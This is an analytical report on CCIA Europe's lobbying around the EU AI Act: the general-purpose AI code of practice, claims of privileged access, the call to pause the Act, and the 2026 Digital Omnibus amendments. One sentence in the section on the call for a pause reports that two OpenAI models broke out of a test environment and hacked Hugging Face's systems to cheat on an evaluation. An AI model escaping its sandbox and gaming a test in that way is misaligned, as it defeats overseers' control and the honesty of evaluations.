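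The complaint about time was better founded. CCIA Europe said participants had only ten days to review the first draft, and questioned how the experts could have digested hundreds of responses in the following two weeks. Its usual opponents also thought the process was rushed. The European Writers' Council, one of the 39 organisations, complained to the Commission of a "rushed procedure". Some civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process, so short deadlines probably hurt them more than they hurt Google. Participants had nearly three weeks to review the third draft.

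By July de Champris was criticising "major delays and missed deadlines". CCIA Europe had itself asked for more time, which was consistent with his criticism because the experts' delay did not move the date on which the law applied. As of 10 July, the Commission had also not yet published its guidelines on who counts as a GPAI provider. De Champris concluded that companies needed more time to comply. By then, CCIA Europe had widened this demand into a call to pause the Act.

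### Fundamental rights

Civil society groups thought the code did too little. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe, a digital rights group, told Kroet that under the third draft it "would remain optional" for providers to consider and reduce the most serious risks to fundamental rights. The draft required providers to assess every risk on one list, such as help with nuclear weapons, but put discrimination and other rights violations on a second list of risks they could choose to consider.

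According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the experts argued that a model's maker cannot foresee every use, so the companies that build products on the model should be responsible for rights violations. CCIA Europe had made much the same argument about models in general in 2023. But a bias that a model picks up in training can reach every product built on it, and each product's developer would have to find it separately.

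The final code is a compromise. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other possible risks, including those to fundamental rights, and determine which are systemic. Considering these other risks is therefore no longer optional, but the company largely decides whether they need a full assessment.

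The Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights, which gave civil society a legal argument that CCIA Europe's statements did not address. CCIA Europe complained that the code went beyond the Act, but on fundamental rights the code arguably falls short of what the Act requires.

### The charge of privileged access

Each side also thought the process favoured the other. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl published that April, concluded that large technology companies had structural advantages and used them to weaken the code.

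Its evidence on access is strong. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, made up nearly half of those reportedly invited. The roughly 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops, and sources said they never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through an app and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

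The European Commission openly offered providers separate workshops in its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The workshops can reasonably be defended, since a company that has to carry out a test knows things about its cost and feasibility that others don't. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. The workshops also put CCIA Europe's 5% figure in context, since providers were a small share of the participants but had these sessions to themselves.

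The investigators also looked at the AI Office's consultants. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and the think tank CEPS had Apple, Google and Meta among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings but also reviewed or summarised written comments. An expert on conflicts of interest told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict but may be politically problematic. At a CCIA Europe roundtable, Padova had warned against relying on consultants, though for different reasons.

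The Commission did not reply to the investigators before publication. In June the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). Later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati separately accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as drafting neared its end, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025).

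It is harder to show that access changed the text. The best example is discrimination. In lobby papers, Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional list, and the experts moved it there in the third draft. They also softened several copyright measures that the companies had attacked. The experts may have had their own reasons, but the changes closely match the companies' lobbying. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said model providers had "obtained important concessions" in the final code, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code still included external evaluation, which CCIA Europe had opposed throughout.

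### What signing brings, and who signed

De Champris said in July that companies that signed the code remained at a disadvantage compared with those that didn't. His reasoning was that if the code demands more than the Act, a company that doesn't sign has less to do.

The European Commission denies that the code adds any obligations, and its *General FAQ* describes several advantages of signing. The Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the code. Other companies have to show by other means that they comply with the Act, and the Commission expects them to explain how, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. A company can withdraw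 its signature at any time.

A non-signatory can skip an external evaluation, but it may have to persuade the Commission that its own method is as good. The code therefore serves as a standard even for companies that reject it, which partly supports CCIA Europe's complaint about scope but undermines its claim that signatories are worse off. Signatories still face questions from the Commission, which asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

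Companies' decisions on whether to sign are a better test of the claim. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. The table shows the position in September 2026 according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, with "CCIA" after companies known to be members.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed | Amazon (CCIA), Google (CCIA), AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
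| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Invited to the provider workshops but not on the list | Apple (CCIA), Meta (CCIA), among others |

Meta did not sign the code. Its chief lobbyist had said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. xAI has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

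De Champris's warning of December 2024 came true for Meta but not for most of the leading American and European developers. CCIA Europe thought the code still lacked the major improvements it had demanded and called it disproportionate, yet its members Amazon and Google signed. They may have wanted the Commission's goodwill, or found the code less onerous than CCIA Europe suggested. The warning may still have been useful in bargaining, because the code would have been worth little if the big developers had refused to sign it. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

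## The call for a pause and the 2026 amendments

Industry groups complained about the Act's timetable months before CCIA Europe asked for a pause. On 17 January 2025, eight digital lobby groups told the European Commission that putting the Act into practice was "complex and burdensome" and that the deadlines were too short, according to Stieffatre's *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU*. CCIA Europe may have been one of the eight, but BSA (2025), which led the statement, doesn't name its seven partners, and the *Joint Industry Statement on the Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) from Orgalim, which was also behind the statement, describes the signatories only in general terms.

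CCIA Europe did sign a different statement that month, published by MedTech Europe (2025). It asked the Commission to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal for common rules on compensation when AI causes harm. The Commission dropped the proposal in February because it foresaw no agreement, IAPP reported in *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025). In May, CCIA Europe and other trade bodies asked for enough time to comply in a joint statement on the code of practice, published by EuroISPA (2025).

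### The call of June 2025

CCIA Europe made the demand more firmly in *Making the Apply AI Strategy work* (June 2025), its response to a Commission consultation on spreading the use of AI in industry and government. The GPAI duties would apply in less than two months, and the code of practice, the guidelines on the GPAI rules and the template for the training-data summary were still missing. CCIA Europe asked the Commission to postpone the timetable. It also wanted a delay wherever technical standards were late, and time for companies to correct good-faith mistakes before facing any penalties.

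On 26 June, as the EU's heads of government met in Brussels, CCIA Europe urged them to "stop the clock". Friedlaender said that "Europe cannot lead on AI with one foot on the brake" and that critical parts of the Act were missing just weeks before the rules applied. De Champris said leaders should instruct the Commission to "pause and simplify" if they were serious about Europe's "€3.4 trillion AI promise".

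The case for more time on the model rules was good. The Act set the code's deadline three months before the duties began, so legislators evidently meant to give companies time to prepare. Delays by the drafters and the Commission left companies about three weeks. However, the duties had been in the law since 2024, and companies could start documenting their models or write a copyright policy without waiting for the code.

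CCIA Europe also proposed no end date for the pause. It wanted the pause to last until all the missing elements were in place, which would have given companies that disliked the code a reason to prolong the drafting.

The call for a pause combined two problems that needed different solutions. The documents on GPAI models were weeks away, so a short extension could have been enough for them. The standards for high-risk systems were much further off, and the high-risk rules would not start to apply until August 2026. Solving that problem required a change to the law.

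### Where the €3.4 trillion comes from

CCIA Europe described the €3.4 trillion as the Commission's projection of what AI would add to the EU economy by 2030. ALLAI's *Apply AI Strategy Submission of Evidence* (2025), a critical response to the same consultation, says the Commission's call for evidence suggested that generative AI could "unlock" up to that amount.

The €3.4 trillion figure probably comes from Amazon, a CCIA member. Amazon's *AI adoption forecast to unleash €600 billion growth in Europe's economy* presents a study by the consultancy Strand Partners for Amazon's cloud business. The study forecast that AI would add €600 billion, bringing the total impact of *all* technology adoption to €3.4 trillion by 2030, up from the €2.8 trillion forecast a year earlier. AI therefore accounts for about 18% of the number CCIA Europe attributed to it. Others have made the same mistake, including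 the World Economic Forum in *More than a third of European businesses have adopted AI*. If Amazon's study is the source, a member of the association commissioned the figure, the Commission repeated it, and the association then quoted it as the Commission's.

Even the correct figure of €600 billion would not show how much a pause is worth, because nobody estimated how much of it the Act's deadlines put at risk. The same study includes a more relevant survey, in which 21% of European businesses called compliance and legal uncertainty a significant barrier to adopting digital technology. These businesses planned to invest 48% less in technology over three years than those without such concerns. This gives some support to the view that unclear rules are costly, but the survey covered digital rules in general, and a suspension without an end date might have prolonged the uncertainty.

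ALLAI thought the forecast too optimistic in any case. It cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That estimate dates from 2024, and AI has advanced a lot since then.

### "No stop the clock"

CCIA Europe called for the pause five weeks before the GPAI duties applied. On 4 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, "There is no stop the clock" (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). He added that there would be no grace period either, because the deadlines were set in a legal text. Only Parliament and the Council could change that text.

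The demand also came from European governments and companies. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) reported that Poland had raised a possible pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June and that the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years. Airbus and Mistral were among the companies that signed an open letter asking for a two-year delay. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy, had considered some form of delay before the Commission ruled it out.

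Opponents of a delay feared that it would go further than the missing documents required. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said the Commission's "obsession with competitiveness and deregulation" was putting fundamental rights at risk for the benefit of large technology companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, found a delay acceptable but worried that a long one would make the law lose the momentum it needed.

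All three missing documents came out in July, and the GPAI duties applied on 2 August 2025 as planned. Regnier had said there was no grace period, which was correct about the duties but less so about the penalties, because the Act gave the Commission no power to fine GPAI providers for another year. The law therefore already gave these providers the time CCIA Europe had requested to correct mistakes before facing penalties.

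That year ended shortly after an incident that strengthened the case for enforcement. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Days later, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents and test such models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of 36 is small for this task, but if legislators had delayed the whole timetable by the two years that Airbus, Mistral and others requested, the Commission would not have had these powers until August 2028.

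### The AI Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, four and a half months after ruling out a pause, the European Commission proposed one for high-risk systems in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The proposal did not change the timetable for the main GPAI duties. The rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit would start by 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, would start by 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Both sets of rules could start earlier if the Commission decided that standards and other support were ready. Companies would then have six months to comply with the rules for listed uses and 12 months for products.

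In CCIA Europe's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), Roure called the package, which also covered data protection and cybersecurity, "a promising first step", though he said its narrow scope left much of the EU's digital law untouched. CCIA Europe welcomed the more realistic timelines but regretted that the Commission had not acted on two other requests.

One proposal was to raise the compute threshold for systemic risk, which the Commission can also do without a new law. CCIA Europe called the threshold outdated. More models now cross it, but that is not in itself a reason to raise it, because more powerful models may also be more dangerous.

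The other request concerned copyright. Under recital 106, in the Act's preamble, any company that offers a GPAI model in the EU should follow a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. Suppose a company trains a model in California on European news articles whose publishers have opted out. The copying happened in the United States, so American law would normally apply. Under the recital, the company should still respect the opt-outs if it wants to offer the model in Europe. Legislators wanted to prevent companies from gaining an advantage by training where copyright rules are weaker.

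CCIA Europe objected that copyright is territorial, meaning that each country's law covers acts on its own territory. This legal argument is serious, and stronger because a recital helps to interpret a law but does not create duties on its own. The reply is that the EU is setting a condition for access to its market, as it does for toys made abroad. In June, CCIA Europe also claimed that the requirement was "technically and economically infeasible", which is less convincing. A crawler running in California can obey a website's opt-out as easily as one running in Dublin, although a company can't easily remove a work from a model it has already trained.

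Timing soon became the more urgent concern, because the original high-risk rules would apply from 2 August 2026 unless Parliament and the Council had adopted the Omnibus by then. In CCIA Europe's *Don't Let Digital Simplification Stall, EU Member States Warned by Tech Sector* (2025), published on 4 December, Friedlaender said the postponement of those rules should be in place well before the August deadline. He wanted legislators to ensure that the wider package was "neither dead on arrival, nor delivered too late".

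CCIA Europe's January position paper, *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), said that if negotiations stalled, the Commission should put the new dates in a separate proposal and leave the more difficult amendments for later. This was sensible and would also have given critics more time to examine those amendments. The paper's eight recommendations no longer covered the compute threshold or the reach of copyright.

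The paper asked for fixed dates in place of the Commission's flexible ones. In June 2025, CCIA Europe had wanted a pause for as long as standards were unavailable, and the Commission's mechanism came close to that. CCIA Europe now objected that companies could not plan around a date the Commission might bring forward. The objection is fair, but fixed dates also let companies keep the full delay even if the standards are ready early.

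Friedlaender was right to worry about timing. Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the law firm Morais Leitão (2026). The Council followed on 29 June. The new law took effect on 27 July, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS noted in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only six days before the old deadline.

### Six requests and the adopted law

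When negotiators reached their deal in May, de Champris said it was disappointing "to see so much effort and political grandstanding yield so few results". CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus*, the statement that quotes him, calls the postponement of the high-risk rules "the bare minimum". The table compares six requests with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus as adopted. Five of the requests come from the January paper, and the sixth, on registration, comes from BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which CCIA Europe signed in April.

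| Request | Commission's proposal | Adopted law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates for high-risk rules: December 2027 and August 2028 | The same dates as latest dates, with an earlier start possible | Fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Granted |
| 12 months' grace for labelling AI-generated content, for new and existing systems | Six months, for marking by existing systems only | Until 2 December 2026, for marking by existing systems only | Refused |
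| No general duty on companies to ensure AI literacy | Commission and member states to promote literacy instead | Companies must take measures to support literacy, a softer duty than before | Partly granted |
| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias in all AI systems and models | Allowed | Allowed where strictly necessary, with safeguards | Granted, with conditions |
| No registration of systems that providers exempt from the high-risk class | Registration dropped | Registration kept | Refused |
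| Small-firm relief for all companies | Extended to somewhat larger firms, "small mid-caps" | Extended to small mid-caps | Refused |

The fixed dates were the most valuable of CCIA Europe's requests, and the only one going beyond the Commission's proposal that was granted in full. Parliament and the Council had both supported them by April, so the group was asking for something the legislators already wanted. The legislators were stricter than the Commission on labelling, literacy and registration, which explains some of de Champris's disappointment. But a 16-month delay for hiring and credit systems is a significant result for a group that had asked for a pause.

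The request on bias had the best justification. To find out whether a recruitment tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, a developer usually needs to know which applicants belong to it, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. The 2024 Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council accepted that harmful bias can also arise in other systems and through deployers' actions. They kept the safeguards, and the new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, permits such processing only "exceptionally".

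CCIA Europe's argument about small firms was weaker. It said that a system's danger depends on its nature and use, not on the size of its maker. That is true, but the relief mainly covers simpler documentation and quality management, and adjusted penalties. The same paperwork costs a company of 50 people a much larger share of its budget than it costs Google. If every company had the relief, it would become the general rule.

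Registration matters because providers grant themselves this exemption, and an entry in the EU database lets regulators and the public see and question the decision. CCIA Europe and its co-signatories called the requirement a disproportionate burden. But the provider must document its assessment anyway, so registering should add little work.

### Labelling AI-generated content

Article 50 of the Act contains the transparency duties that apply to many ordinary AI products. Two of them concerned CCIA Europe most:

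- Under Article 50(2), providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect that a machine made it.
- Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

A provider can mark an image with a hidden pattern in its pixels or with information attached to the file. Text is harder to mark. One method makes the model use certain words slightly more often, which leaves a statistical trace that software can detect, but the trace is weak in short texts and rewriting can remove it. In January CCIA Europe asked legislators to postpone the marking of text until effective methods existed and to exempt computer code entirely, since marking could damage how it works. That concern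 is reasonable for methods that alter the code itself, but less so for information stored alongside it.

CCIA Europe also complained about timing, much as it had over the GPAI code. In May, the Commission had still not finished its guidelines or a separate code of practice on labelling. CCIA Europe warned that developers and deployers would have "almost no time to comply by 2 August". This was accurate for new systems and for deployers, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this as a cut in the grace period from six months to three, though 2 August to 2 December is four months.

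The other labelling duties took effect on 2 August, and the extra time for existing systems has now run out. Twelve months would have given providers more time to adopt the new code's methods, but people would have gone another year without being able to rely on AI-generated images and videos being marked.

### Objections to the Omnibus

The Omnibus had met strong opposition from the start. Agence Europe's *'omnibus' simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* reported that the digital rights network EDRi called on legislators to "reject any weakening" of the AI Act. The Greens in Parliament accused the Commission of seeming to cave in to the Trump administration and "Big Tech lobbies".

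CCIA had given its critics some grounds for that suspicion. In March 2025 it joined the US Chamber of Commerce and others in a letter urging the American government to oppose foreign rules that could impede US AI companies, according to Agence Europe's *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*. But European governments and companies wanted a delay too. By November, Germany and France, which both vote in the Council, were jointly supporting a one-year postponement of some obligations.

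Before the trilogue in spring 2026, experts and civil society groups also attacked the procedure. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, they said that the proposal went far beyond the "technical changes" it was supposed to make and that the Commission had not followed basic democratic procedures. CCIA Europe had criticised the 2023 deal as hasty, but it was now urging legislators to act quickly.

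The best reply to the critics is that the standards were late. A company can comply without them, but it has to work out for itself what the law means by, for example, adequate accuracy or human oversight, and may later find that it guessed wrong. The legislators acknowledged in the preamble to the Omnibus that late standards, and member states' delays in setting up authorities and assessment procedures, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This justifies postponing the high-risk rules, but it has little bearing on registration or AI literacy, neither of which depends on technical standards.

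Postponement also disadvantages the people the rules are meant to protect. Someone rejected by recruitment software in 2027 can still rely on data protection and discrimination law, but not on the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight. Some of the effect will last beyond December 2027, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems.
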